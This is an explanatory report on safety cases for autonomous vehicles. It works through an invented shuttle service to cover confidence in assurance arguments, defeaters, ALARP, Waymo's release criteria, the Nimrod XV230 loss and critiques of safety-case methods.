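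UL 4600 sets no numerical limit on risk. Conforming to it means that the safety case is complete and argues well that the system meets a definition of acceptable risk that the company chose. Suppose the shuttle company set its limit at three injury crashes per million km, three times the average driver's rate in the invented figures. An assessor could object that the limit is unreasonable, but UL 4600 contains no figure to support the objection.

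ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating vehicles with Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which is the engineering that supplies the evidence. It is a technical specification, a type of document ISO uses for subjects not yet ready for a full standard and normally reviews after three years. A company that follows it still has to set its own target and build its own argument.

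Shipping and aviation are at an earlier stage. The International Maritime Organization planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026 and aims to have a mandatory one in force on 1 January 2032. In November 2025, EASA, the European aviation safety agency, opened a consultation on its first detailed proposal on trustworthy AI. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

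### What the shuttle company can use

Standards and law set minimum requirements for the company. A shuttle with 0.3 injury crashes per million km would be safer than the careful driver, who has 0.5, but the company still couldn't run it with illegal brakes. Compliance also saves work, because the company can cite an approved test for the parking brake in the safety case and focus its argument on the crossings.

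Standards also help the company find hazards it has missed. Suppose its engineers list 60 hazards, then go through the standards and find 50, of which 40 were already on their list. Together the two lists contain 70 hazards. If the lists are independent, the engineers probably found about 80% of all hazards, since they had listed 40 of the standards' 50. The total would then be about 75, with about five on neither list. But the engineers have probably read the standards before, which makes the lists overlap more than independent ones would, so the number missing is likely to be higher.

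The compliance record should therefore have a row for each requirement, listing the assessment that checks it, the evidence and the safety case claim it supports. An empty assessment cell marks one of Britain's mismatches, where no assessment checks the requirement, so the company should check it itself. An empty claim cell may mean that the requirement is a purely legal duty, or that the safety case omits a subject it should cover. The company also needs to look for claims in the safety case that match no requirement. For example, the claim that a shuttle stays still after hitting a person has no row, so the drills with the dummy must support it.

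## Weighing the parts against each other

The shuttle company now has a claim and some evidence for every part of its skeleton. Whoever decides whether the shuttles may run needs to know how much risk each part removes and how strongly the evidence supports that estimate. Engineers call the strength of this support confidence. A 30 km/h limit on one street removes only a little risk, but confidence in it is high because the route software enforces the limit. A new underbody sensor might prevent most injuries to people trapped under a shuttle, but confidence in it is low because the company has tried it on only six dummies.

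*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty in the world, such as how many sensors will fail on a trip, from uncertainty about the world, such as whether the tests were conclusive. Better sensors reduce the first, but only better evidence reduces the second. A company that confuses them may buy another camera when it needs to test the ones it has.

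### What a single score hides

A manager who averages the scores of the seven parts can miss a serious failure in one of them. Suppose an assessor gives six parts 95 points out of 100 and functional safety 40, because the supplier developed the brakes to level B instead of the required level D. The average is 87, so with a pass mark of 85 the shuttles would go into service with those brakes.

Giving functional safety more weight doesn't solve the problem. It would need over 18% of the total weight for a failure there to bring the overall score below 85. Any other part could also fail, so each would need over 18% too, and seven such weights add up to more than 100%. The company can avoid this by setting a separate minimum for each part, so that a high score on one part can't offset a low score on another.

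A fall in total deaths can hide a rise in deaths among pedestrians. Koopman and Widen (2024) therefore argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that a vehicle should meet several criteria at once, including no shift of risk to vulnerable groups, no negligent driving and conformity with industry standards. Menon and Alexander note in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* that the people who take on the extra risk may never have agreed to it. They propose that developers state which ethical principles govern their trade-offs and show in an assurance case that the design follows them.

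Rushby (2017), a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, argues for aggregating, using the example of DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. The standard sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 69, 62 and 26 for the next three levels. Less critical software gets less scrutiny by design, and Rushby says engineers need to measure how much assurance they lose. An approval authority reviewing many applications has a similar need, because it has to treat them consistently.

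Both verbal and numerical estimates of risk can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about the rubber seals in cold weather. A regulator could use minimums to decide which applications are acceptable, and a number to decide which of those deserve a closer look.

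### The arithmetic of doubt

Suppose the service is safe only if five claims all hold, and the company is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If at most one claim can be false, the doubts add up to 25% and the chance is 75%. If all the doubt comes from a single cause that would falsify all five claims, such as a dishonest test department, the chance is 95%. The chance that all five hold is therefore between 75% and 95%, however the doubts are connected.

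Doubt shrinks when several lines of evidence support the same claim. If track tests and recorded drives each leave 5% doubt about the pedestrian detector, and the doubts are independent, the chance that both are misleading is 0.25%. If engineers labelled the images for both with the same faulty software, the doubt could still be 5%. Compared with independent errors, a shared cause of error raises confidence that several claims all hold, but it can remove the benefit of a second line of evidence for one claim.

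Doubt also limits the value of a very low failure rate. Suppose the company claims that the backup brake fails in at most a fraction *p* of emergencies, and puts the probability that this claim is false at *x*. If the claim is false, the brake could fail every time, so the expected chance of failure is at most (1 − *x*)*p* + *x*, or *x* + *p* − *xp*.

With *p* = 0.0001 and *x* = 0.01, the bound is about 0.0101, a hundred times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt. A brake ten times better would lower the bound by less than 1%, whereas halving the doubt would nearly halve it. However, this worst case assumes that a brake that misses its target fails every time, which is rarely true. If the company can show beyond serious doubt that even such a brake works 99 times in 100, the bound drops to about 0.0002. A modest claim that is almost certain can therefore be more useful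 than an ambitious one with 1% doubt.

Experience after launch reduces doubt at a rate that depends on the company's initial confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give a rule of thumb in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. If engineers are 95% sure that a system has no critical faults, and it runs for *n* hours without a critical failure, they can expect about 10*n* more hours without one.

The shuttles together run 300 hours a day, so a month without a critical failure would support about ten more. With 95% prior confidence that they have no hidden fault, the chance of getting through those ten months would be about 96%, even if such a fault had the failure rate least favourable to the prediction. With prior confidence of only 50%, the chance would be about 60%. The method therefore relies on the initial 95%, which has to come from design analysis, tests and a trustworthy organisation.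 That confidence has to be reassessed after a major software release.

### Bayesian networks and belief functions

A Bayesian network is a diagram of claims joined by arrows, with a table for each claim that gives its probability for every combination of the claims that feed it. For the shuttles, "the depot is well run" could feed both "the brake inspections are sound" and "the cameras are clean". The network can then account for a shared cause that multiplying the claims' probabilities together would miss. But a claim with five yes-or-no inputs needs 32 probabilities, and few engineers could defend more than a handful of them.

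*Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for cars, prepared two versions of the same argument. The company wrote one in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) because outside auditors expect that format, and built the other as a Bayesian network to convince its own safety engineers.

Belief functions, from a theory by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, let an analyst divide each judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, so that ignorance is represented separately. A company that has never tested its shuttles at night would record no belief, no disbelief and complete uncertainty. If it used an ordinary probability of 50% instead, that figure would look the same as the result of 200 night tests of which the shuttles passed half.

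Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Five used Bayesian networks, six used belief functions or related theories, and one used weighted averages. The researchers slightly changed the inventors' own examples to look for implausible results, and found them for nine of the methods. They had no worked example for two others, and the remaining method's example did not suit the exercise.

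Some methods gave a reassuring result even when evidence was missing or contradicted the claim. Others were sensitive to how the author had divided the hazards. Simple multiplication has the second problem. If a company is 99% sure of each claim, multiplying gives 95% for five claims and 61% for fifty, so describing the same shuttle in more detail lowers the calculated confidence.

The inventors had little evidence that their methods worked. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged arguments on a five-point scale. The method's results differed from the students' judgements by about 0.7 to 1.1 points, and the students differed from their own earlier judgements by about 0.6 to 1.0. A survey about another method collected the opinions of 21 safety experts, which are weak evidence of its accuracy. Thirteen agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight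 were neutral.

Graydon and Holloway conclude that these methods need further validation before anyone recommends them as a basis for putting a critical system into service. Their conclusion is persuasive, because a wrong number can hide a missing test. But it does not show that assessors do better without the methods, and the students' inconsistency suggests that unaided judgement is unreliable too. Only a comparison on systems whose later safety record is known could show which approach is more reliable.

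### Hunting for defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or a step of the argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which only weaken the reason for believing it. If the claim is that shuttles give way to pedestrians at crossings, a report that one drove past a waiting pedestrian would be a rebutting defeater, and the discovery that every test dummy wore a bright jacket would be an undercutting one.

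The search for defeaters is central to Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), its manifesto, calls for a systematic search that includes full countercases against the system. The assessor first checks that the argument is logically sound and then challenges it. The company must answer each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt that poses negligible risk. The aim is an argument that no credible new information would overturn.

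Bloomfield and Rushby judge a piece of evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a shuttle that gives way at night would pass a daylight track test 99% of the time, and one that doesn't would pass 90% of the time. The ratio is 1.1, so passing is almost no evidence that the shuttle gives way at night. A night test with a dark dummy would provide much stronger evidence if the pass rates were 99% and 5%, a ratio of about 20.

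The simplest way to report progress is to count the defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes Baconian probability, a notation in which 7|9 means that the author has resolved seven of nine defeaters. It does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. A company could move from 7|9 to 27|29 by listing and resolving twenty trivial defeaters while the two important ones stay open.

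Bloomfield and Rushby assign probabilities only after checking the argument's logic and searching for reasons it might be wrong. They used to multiply the confidence in every claim, but no longer recommend this for general use because the result is always very low and hardly depends on the argument. Their new rules depend on how the claims relate. For independent lines of evidence, they multiply the doubts. For claims about separate hazards, they average the confidence in each claim, weighted by that hazard's share of the risk. In their example, confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in claims with weights of 60%, 30% and 10% gives an overall confidence of 90.5%.

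That figure estimates how much of the original worry has been removed. The chance that all three claims hold is lower, about 68% if they are independent and at most 80% even if they are not. The average would still be 82.5% with no confidence at all in the claim about the smallest hazard, so it can hide an unsupported claim, as Graydon and Holloway warned. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their method avoids the earlier counterexamples. It has some protection because an unsupported claim should fail the logical check before anyone calculates an average.

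In another of their examples, testing gives 95% confidence and a separate analysis of the software gives 90%, so together they give 99.5% if they are independent. The assessor is only 90% sure that they are, and multiplies 99.5% by 90% to get 89.5%, which is less than testing gave alone. But testing still gives 95% confidence if the two are not independent. Weighting the two possibilities by their probabilities gives at least 99%.

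The method also leaves practitioners to propose their own thresholds, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out. Chen and colleagues, who apply Assurance 2.0 to self-driving vehicles, still see limitations in how it measures confidence and manages residual doubts. For the shuttles, the method's most useful contribution is the search, which a small company can carry out with a whiteboard and an engineer from another project.

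### Gross disproportion

The earlier speed cut on the busy street prevents one injury crash every five years and adds a minute to each passenger's trip. If the company values preventing an injury crash at £100,000, the benefit is £20,000 a year. If 150,000 passengers a year each lose a minute worth 20p, the cost is £30,000 a year.

The shuttles have to slow down, even though the speed cut costs one and a half times its benefit and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. Under ALARP, the company can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and a ratio of 1.5 is not gross disproportion. The company could refuse a redesign that cost £600,000 a year for the same benefit, because the ratio would be 30.

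No statute fixes how far a safety measure's cost must exceed its benefit before a company may reject it. British practitioners often use multiples from about 2 to 10, with higher ones for greater risks. The company and its regulator could therefore disagree over a sensor that costs £100,000 a year, five times its estimated benefit. But if the sensor might prevent three times as many crashes as the engineers think, the ratio could be as low as 1.7, and the company should hesitate to refuse it.

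The value of evidence has to be calculated differently, because tests can prevent injuries only by changing what the company does. If the shuttles will stop at dusk whatever the night tests show, the £50,000 for those tests is better spent on the crossing.

### What can make up for what

One part can make up for another if it acts against the same harm and keeps working when the weak part fails.

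| Strong part | Weak part | Does it compensate? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower ODD | Perception in heavy rain | Yes, if the company knows the limit and clears the streets in time |
| Backup brake | Unproven main brake | Yes, unless both depend on one power supply |
| Remote assistants | Detector that misses pedestrians | No, because the shuttle doesn't ask for help |
| Fast emergency response | Frequent crashes | In part, because it limits injuries but prevents no crashes |
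| Valid certificate | No crossing tests at night | No, unless the authority tested crossings at night |
| Good safety culture | Weak design | Only over time, as people find faults and fix them |
| Good test results | Culture that hides failures | No, because the results become doubtful |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the company is 80% sure that a shuttle meets its requirement, and an honestly reported test passes every good shuttle and 5% of bad ones. A pass then raises confidence to about 99%. If testers repeat a failed run until it succeeds and delete the failures, 60% of bad shuttles might pass, and a pass would raise confidence to only 87%. If testers would never report a failure, confidence stays at 80% however many tests they run.

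More testing by the same people therefore can't repair the damage. The company needs evidence that those people can't edit, such as tests by an outside laboratory or logs that go straight to the assessor.

An overall improvement in safety can also hide a part that reduces it. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. For example, a company may add automatic emergency braking, which makes a vehicle much safer, and automated driving, which makes it somewhat more dangerous. The vehicle is still safer than the average car, which is older and often lacks emergency braking. They cite an analysis in which early users of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than off, although the cars did much better than the American fleet as a whole. The shuttle company should therefore also compare its shuttles with human-driven minibuses that have the same brakes and sensors.

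### Where safety measures conflict

In the earlier example of a failing steering motor, the shuttle can stop in its lane or creep to a lay-by. Creeping carries a 1 in 50,000 chance of an injury crash, while stopping carries a 1 in a million chance for each driver who passes. The risks are equal when 20 drivers pass during the 20-minute wait for recovery, or 60 vehicles an hour. In heavier traffic, the shuttle should creep to the lay-by.

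If the estimate for creeping could be five times too high or too low, the break-even point could be anywhere from 12 to 300 vehicles an hour. The rush-hour and late-Sunday answers stay the same across that range, so the company needs better evidence only for traffic in between. A single oncoming car can also make stopping the wrong choice. Koopman and Widen give an example, inspired by a real robotaxi crash, of a car that turns across a road, detects that an oncoming car will not slow down, and stops in that car's lane.

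Koopman and Widen describe how public pressure after crashes at emergency scenes could push a manufacturer into an update before anyone has data on how its cars compare with human drivers. But delaying a fix can also lead to injuries. For example, suppose a fault would injure somebody about once in 500 days. A fix is ready today, but it has a 5% chance of introducing a new fault that would injure somebody once in 100 days and take 30 days to find. Six weeks of testing would cut that chance to 1%, but the original fault would remain in the cars during that time.

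| Choice | Expected injuries |
|---|---|
| Release the fix today | 0.015 |
| Test for six weeks with the old software in full service | 0.087 |
| Test for six weeks and avoid 90% of the situations that trigger the fault | 0.011 |

The restriction keeps the danger off the street while the company gathers evidence. It disrupts the timetable, so the people who run the service may resist it. If no restriction can avoid the trigger, the quick release is better on these figures.

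**Supervision and vigilance.** The company could put an attendant with an emergency-stop button in every shuttle. Suppose the fleet makes 22 dangerous driving mistakes a year, and one in 20 injures somebody. Attendants also press the button wrongly 44 times a year, and one in 100 of these stops injures a passenger who falls. Attendants who catch 70% of the mistakes prevent 0.77 injuries a year and cause 0.44. If boredom means they catch only 20%, they prevent 0.22 and still cause 0.44, so the shuttles would be safer without them.

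Attendants do more good than harm only if they catch more than 40% of the driving system's mistakes, and the company should measure that share by staging mistakes on a closed road. If the share is lower, the company can still employ attendants to help passengers and keep the doors clear, but the safety case should give them no credit for supervising the driving.

### How Waymo decides on a release

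Waymo has published the most detailed account of how a company combines such judgements. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria the company uses to review each release.

| Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, performance limits and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
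| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its checks |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that other road users cause, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Crash rates by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
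| High severity | Scenarios that could cause serious injuries |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by their worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Open issues above "very low" risk, and how fast staff close them |
| Field safety | New hazards that appear in service |

Some criteria measure how the car drives, and others check whether people have finished their work and done it rigorously. The criterion for impeded progress deals directly with the conflict over stopping. Reviewers compare the rates of improper stops and strandings with targets for places near fast roads, delays to other vehicles, cars that staff have to recover, and crashes these events may cause.

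Favarò and colleagues consider it impossible at present to combine such different risks into a fully numerical total, so senior staff form an overall judgement from how each criterion compares with its target. No criterion formally outranks the others, and one missed target seldom decides the outcome. But single events have blocked whole deployments and restricted services that were already running.

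Waymo can attach limits to an approval. It can leave dense fog out of the ODD, release the software to part of the fleet first, cap the total mileage, or give fewer miles to a city where the cars have less experience. A mileage cap limits how many people a mistaken approval could hurt, though it doesn't make any single trip safer.

Three groups take part in the release decision. The expert responsible for each method reports on the release and proposes targets. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews the reports and recommends a decision. The Safety Board approves the targets and the release, and can refuse either. After launch, the field safety programme can lead to a partial or complete suspension of the service. A separate team writes the safety case and tests the reasoning behind the criteria, and another internal reviewer checks that team for bias.

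Experts use their judgement to set the targets, decide how much weight newer criteria get, and estimate how severe a bug could be. This lets them notice a dangerous combination that a formula would miss. But Favarò and colleagues don't publish the targets, and everyone they describe as able to say no works for Waymo, so an outsider can't tell whether a good crash rate has ever outweighed a poor result near cyclists.

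The system also missed at least one serious fault. Three months after the paper appeared, Waymo released the software that drove cars past stopped school buses, although Waymo's criteria cover both traffic law and pedestrians. Favarò and colleagues accept that the criteria are not sufficient alone, and want industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks, which would let an outside assessor check at least some of the comparisons.

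### Deciding on the shuttles

The shuttle company can attach limits to an approval, as Waymo does, and also let outsiders refuse it. The company's safety manager, the manufacturer and an independent assessor each have a veto. A majority vote would work like an average, because two satisfied members could outvote the one who had found the problem with the brakes.

The assessor used that veto when the supplier had developed the brakes to level B. The supplier has since reworked them to level D, and the assessor has checked the result. The current findings for the other parts, again invented, are below.

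| Part | Finding | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Performance limits | Few crossing tests after dark | Daylight service only |
| Operational risk | Streets clear five minutes after heavy rain starts | Recall at two-thirds of the rain limit |
| Human factors | Assistants answer 96% of requests within a minute, just above the 95% target | A third assistant during the trial |
| Emergency management | A fire crew needed 25 minutes to move a shuttle, and the limit is 15 | No launch until crews succeed in repeated exercises |
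| Safety management and culture | Staff reported half the door contacts in the logs | The assessor receives the logs directly |
| Change management | Engineers traced the last detector update fully | No new features during the trial, and urgent fixes only after a full trace |
| Technical compliance | Permit and approvals match the software | Recheck after every update |

The company then compares its crash rate with the minimum it chose. After cutting speed and excluding heavy rain, and allowing for the five minutes needed to clear the streets, it expects 0.51 injury crashes per million km, or about 50 in 98.5 million km. The rate for careful and competent drivers is 0.5. Suppose 25 of the 50 crashes would happen in the 20.5 million km driven after dark. A daylight-only service would then have 25 crashes in 78 million km, or 0.32 per million km. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.1,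 the company can be about 96% confident that its daylight rate is below 0.5, compared with 46% for the whole service.

But careful drivers also crash less often by day, and Koopman and Widen stress that the human baseline has to match the vehicle's operating conditions. If the careful driver's daylight rate is 0.45, confidence falls to about 90%, which is too low for twenty shuttles and an open-ended permit.

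The safety manager therefore proposes a trial of four shuttles for three months, or about 90,000 km. If the true rate is as bad as 0.7, the trial would cause about 0.06 injury crashes, compared with 0.04 for careful drivers over the same distance, or one extra injury crash in about 45 such trials. The manufacturer and the assessor agree, but the assessor will not give the final signature until the fire crews can move a shuttle within 15 minutes. A good result on the crossings doesn't remove this condition, because it would not help a patient in an ambulance stuck behind a shuttle.

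After three months, the company will have about 180 late detections and 1,800 requests for help to compare with its predictions, but probably no injury crash. None of this data will cover driving after dark, so the decision on an evening service will depend on the night tests.

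## How safety cases go wrong, and whether they work

The independent adviser on the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, signed without reading the reports. The shuttle company's assessor, by contrast, won't sign until fire crews can move a shuttle within 15 minutes.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230 refuelled in the air on its way to a mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, and within a minute the fire breached the pressure hull, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The crew turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The crew could not have reached the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic extinguishers.

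The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out why RAF Nimrod XV230 was lost. Fuel had reached a very hot air duct in a bay next to a fuel tank, most probably after overflowing during refuelling. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), is unusual because much of it concerns the safety case. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the executive summary.

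Most of the wreckage disappeared, and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, said the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. But fuel from any of the three possible sources Haddon-Cave identified would have reached the same hot duct, so the remaining doubt hardly affects his criticism of the safety case.

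Regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case lasted from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems did the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence (MOD) project team did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

The safety case listed the fatal hazard as number H73. BAE Systems left it "Open" and "Unclassified". In all, the company left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. At the handover meetings in 2004, it deliberately did not disclose how many it had left unfinished. The MOD team and QinetiQ both signed off the work, and the MOD team then closed H73 by rating it "Tolerable".

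QinetiQ's representative could easily have checked. Picking five hazards at random from the log would have given a 92% chance of finding at least one open.

Army Technology reports that Baber, who led the MOD team, said his team had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable" and should have graded it higher. Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. But the aircraft had changed during that time. Its makers fitted the first hot duct in about 1969, another for an extra air-conditioning pack in about 1979, and the permanent refuelling system in about 1989. Only flights after 1989 that included refuelling are good evidence about fuel overflowing onto those ducts. If the fleet had, hypothetically, refuelled 3,000 times without a fire, this would rule out with 95% confidence only a rate above one fire in 1,000 refuellings.

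In November 2004, before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". By then the MOD had spent years reorganising and cutting costs. *The Nimrod Review* describes a target of reducing the support organisation's costs by 20% in five years, and a warning of overstretch in a 1998 report on the Nimrod. The MOD team gave the safety case to a relatively junior person to manage, with little supervision.

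### Which part of the argument failed

Several parts of the shuttles' skeleton argument are relevant here. An engineer tracing the 1989 change through every claim it affected would have had to establish where overflowing fuel could run and what hot parts it could reach. The safety case also lacked operational knowledge. The engineers and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, who dealt with the ageing aircraft every day, took no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

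The decisive failure, though, was in the argument that the evidence can be trusted. There is no evidence that anyone has controlled an open hazard. BAE Systems knew how much work was unfinished, but the MOD team and QinetiQ treated the document's existence as that evidence, and neither checked the work properly.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, criticises outsourcing the work to the manufacturer. He recounts his advice to bring safety cases in-house and give a major role to the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The advice to involve those people is better supported than the advice to work in-house. The MOD's own staff rated H73 as tolerable, so doing all the work in-house would not by itself have prevented the mistake, but involving a mechanic who had mopped up fuel in that bay might have.

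The faults were older than the Nimrod's safety case. Lord Cullen, whose Piper Alpha report had led to offshore safety cases, chaired the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Witnesses told him that railway safety cases had become bureaucratic, that hiring consultants to write them was "completely ineffective", and that auditors checked paperwork instead of what happened in practice.

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", so that authors would manage risk instead of assuming safety. The name didn't last, and the Military Aviation Authority's later manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, still calls them safety cases. But its top claim is both that the aircraft is safe to operate and that people are operating it safely. In its worked example, the author has to show both that flying orders are published and that crews follow them.

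### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem is the method. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) examined how regulators decide that a system is safe enough. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that the problems she identifies resemble those Haddon-Cave found.

Her main concern is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. If the shuttle company tells a team to show that the shuttles are safe, the team will collect reasons to think so. Even honest members will run the tests they expect to be informative, explain away an odd failure as a problem with the test rig, and stop when the argument looks complete. A regulator who then reads their well-organised argument sees the shuttle from the team's point of view, and may never think of the question the team left out.

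Leaving test results out of a safety case can make the remaining results almost useless as evidence. Suppose a safe shuttle has a 95% chance of passing each crossing test and an unsafe one has a 60% chance. The team runs 20 tests and reports only ten passes. An unsafe shuttle would pass at least ten of the 20 tests 87% of the time, so those ten passes are almost no evidence that the shuttle is safe. If the regulator sees all 20 results, it can easily tell a safe shuttle from an unsafe one, because an unsafe shuttle would pass 19 or more only about once in 1,900 sets of 20 tests.

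Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes*, a mailing-list thread about a newspaper article, argues that under a required process the developer has to follow every step and doesn't choose what to tell the regulator.

Writing a safety case can also take time away from engineering. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which staff spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe, and gives the Nimrod as its example.

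Haddon-Cave supports the second half of the objection as a description of what happened, but he called safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly and recommended that the MOD keep them. The evidence on bias is more troubling. Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

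### Replies to Leveson

Safety cases may not be especially prone to bias. Ladkin (2014), in the same *NYTimes* thread, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs aren't badly affected by it too. A fixed process also leaves more room for judgement than Leveson allows. The engineers in the earlier brake supplier example followed ISO 26262 and still rated the brakes as if the shuttle had a driver. For an end-to-end driving network, there is not yet a proven process to require.

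Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, safety researchers at York, accept the risk of confirmation bias as a credible objection to safety cases. They reject other objections as based on false premises, such as the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end. If developers start the argument alongside the design, they can still change the product when they find a gap. A rail engineer in the *NYTimes* thread described a three-year project in which 50 people recorded hazards from the first day, along with proof of each correction. At the end he confirmed from the log that every hazard had such proof. He agreed with the point about bias, though, and his is a single account from someone satisfied with the safety case he wrote.

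Independent assessment is the usual remedy, but although the Nimrod had an independent adviser, nobody opened the log. Another contributor to the *NYTimes* thread argues that safety cases increase the need for strong adversarial review, which seems right, since a persuasive document is harder to doubt than a set of test reports. The shuttle company can help by giving the assessor the list of planned tests before it runs them, and every result afterwards. The assessor could also write down the hazards she expects before she reads the argument, so that its structure doesn't determine what she looks for.

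Requiring a search for defeaters, as Assurance 2.0 does, directly counters confirmation bias by making doubt part of the job. It works badly if the people who wrote the safety case do the searching, because they will find the doubts they can answer. An engineer from another project has a better motive if the company praises them for each serious flaw they find.

### Faults in the written argument

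In 2006 Greenwell, Knight and colleagues published a classification of fallacies in safety arguments, based partly on real safety cases. The eight main kinds of fallacy appear below with examples from the shuttles.

| Kind of fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | The remaining hazards are tolerable because the shuttle is safe, and it is safe because the remaining hazards are tolerable |
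| Diversion | The author answers a question about crossings at night with ten pages on the door interlock |
| Fallacious appeal | The camera must be good enough because a famous robotaxi company buys it |
| Mathematical error | Two cameras each miss one pedestrian in 20 in low sun, so together they miss one in 400 |
| Unsupported assertion | "Staff always wash the cameras", with no records |
| Anecdote | A dispatcher once saw a shuttle stop for a child on a tricycle |
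| Omission | The author reports 400 crossing tests but not that they all took place in daylight |
| Shifting language | "Detects pedestrians" means "in time to stop" in the claim and "eventually" in the test report |

None of these problems is visible in the structure of a diagram. Every box in a GSN chart can be neatly linked to the next while the reasoning inside the boxes is circular. Haddon-Cave recalls charts that were yards long and warns of "a false comfort in complexity".

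A word with two meanings can also hide a hazard from a reviewer. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), points out that Chinese engineers use one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Suppose a car's safety case claims that every identified hazard has a countermeasure, but an attacker can install a software update that changes how readily the car detects objects. A reviewer who sees only the word *anquan* may check the hazard analysis and never ask who can sign an update.

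Other faults come from how companies use the safety case. Haddon-Cave cites seven traps described by Tim Kelly, the GSN developer. In an "apologetic" safety case, the author explains why a flawed design is acceptable because a redesign would cost too much. In another trap, the author writes that all hazards "have been acceptably mitigated" and refers the reader to a hazard log that does not fully support this. The Nimrod's sign-off was an extreme case. Kelly also warns that companies hire people who can build a safety argument but too few who can find its flaws.

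### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

The evidence on whether safety cases work is thin, though Leveson's critics have some data. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, hosted by the US Chemical Safety Board, Wilkinson replies that published data, including from the North Sea, do not support her doubts about offshore safety cases. He adds that her paper contains useful reminders of the limits of safety cases.

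A fall in North Sea accidents after 1992 would have several possible causes besides the safety case regulations. The regulations followed Piper Alpha, the worst accident in the industry's history, and a very bad period is usually followed by a better one even if nothing changes. The offshore industry also got a new regulator at about the same time, operators remembered the accident, and equipment improved.

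Disasters are also too rare for their number to show whether safety cases work. Suppose that without safety cases the whole sector would have one disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha every 20 years. The chance of 30 years without one would still be 22%, so a clean record that long is only weak evidence that safety cases work. Gas leaks and minor injuries are common enough to count, but a company with few minor injuries can still have a major hazard, such as a hot duct beside a fuel tank.

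A better study could use the staggered dates of the British rules, which made safety cases compulsory offshore in 1992, on the railways in 1994 and for military aircraft in 2002. If accidents in each industry fell soon after its own date and not after the others', the safety cases would be a more likely cause. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the railway rules arrived as the government broke up British Rail, and the loss of XV230 four years after the military rules is, on its own, little evidence of whether those rules helped.

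A regime that works in Britain may also fail elsewhere. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists the published criticisms of safety cases, including that their value depends on the regulatory culture. A regulator that has few engineers and rarely refuses permission would gain little from longer documents.

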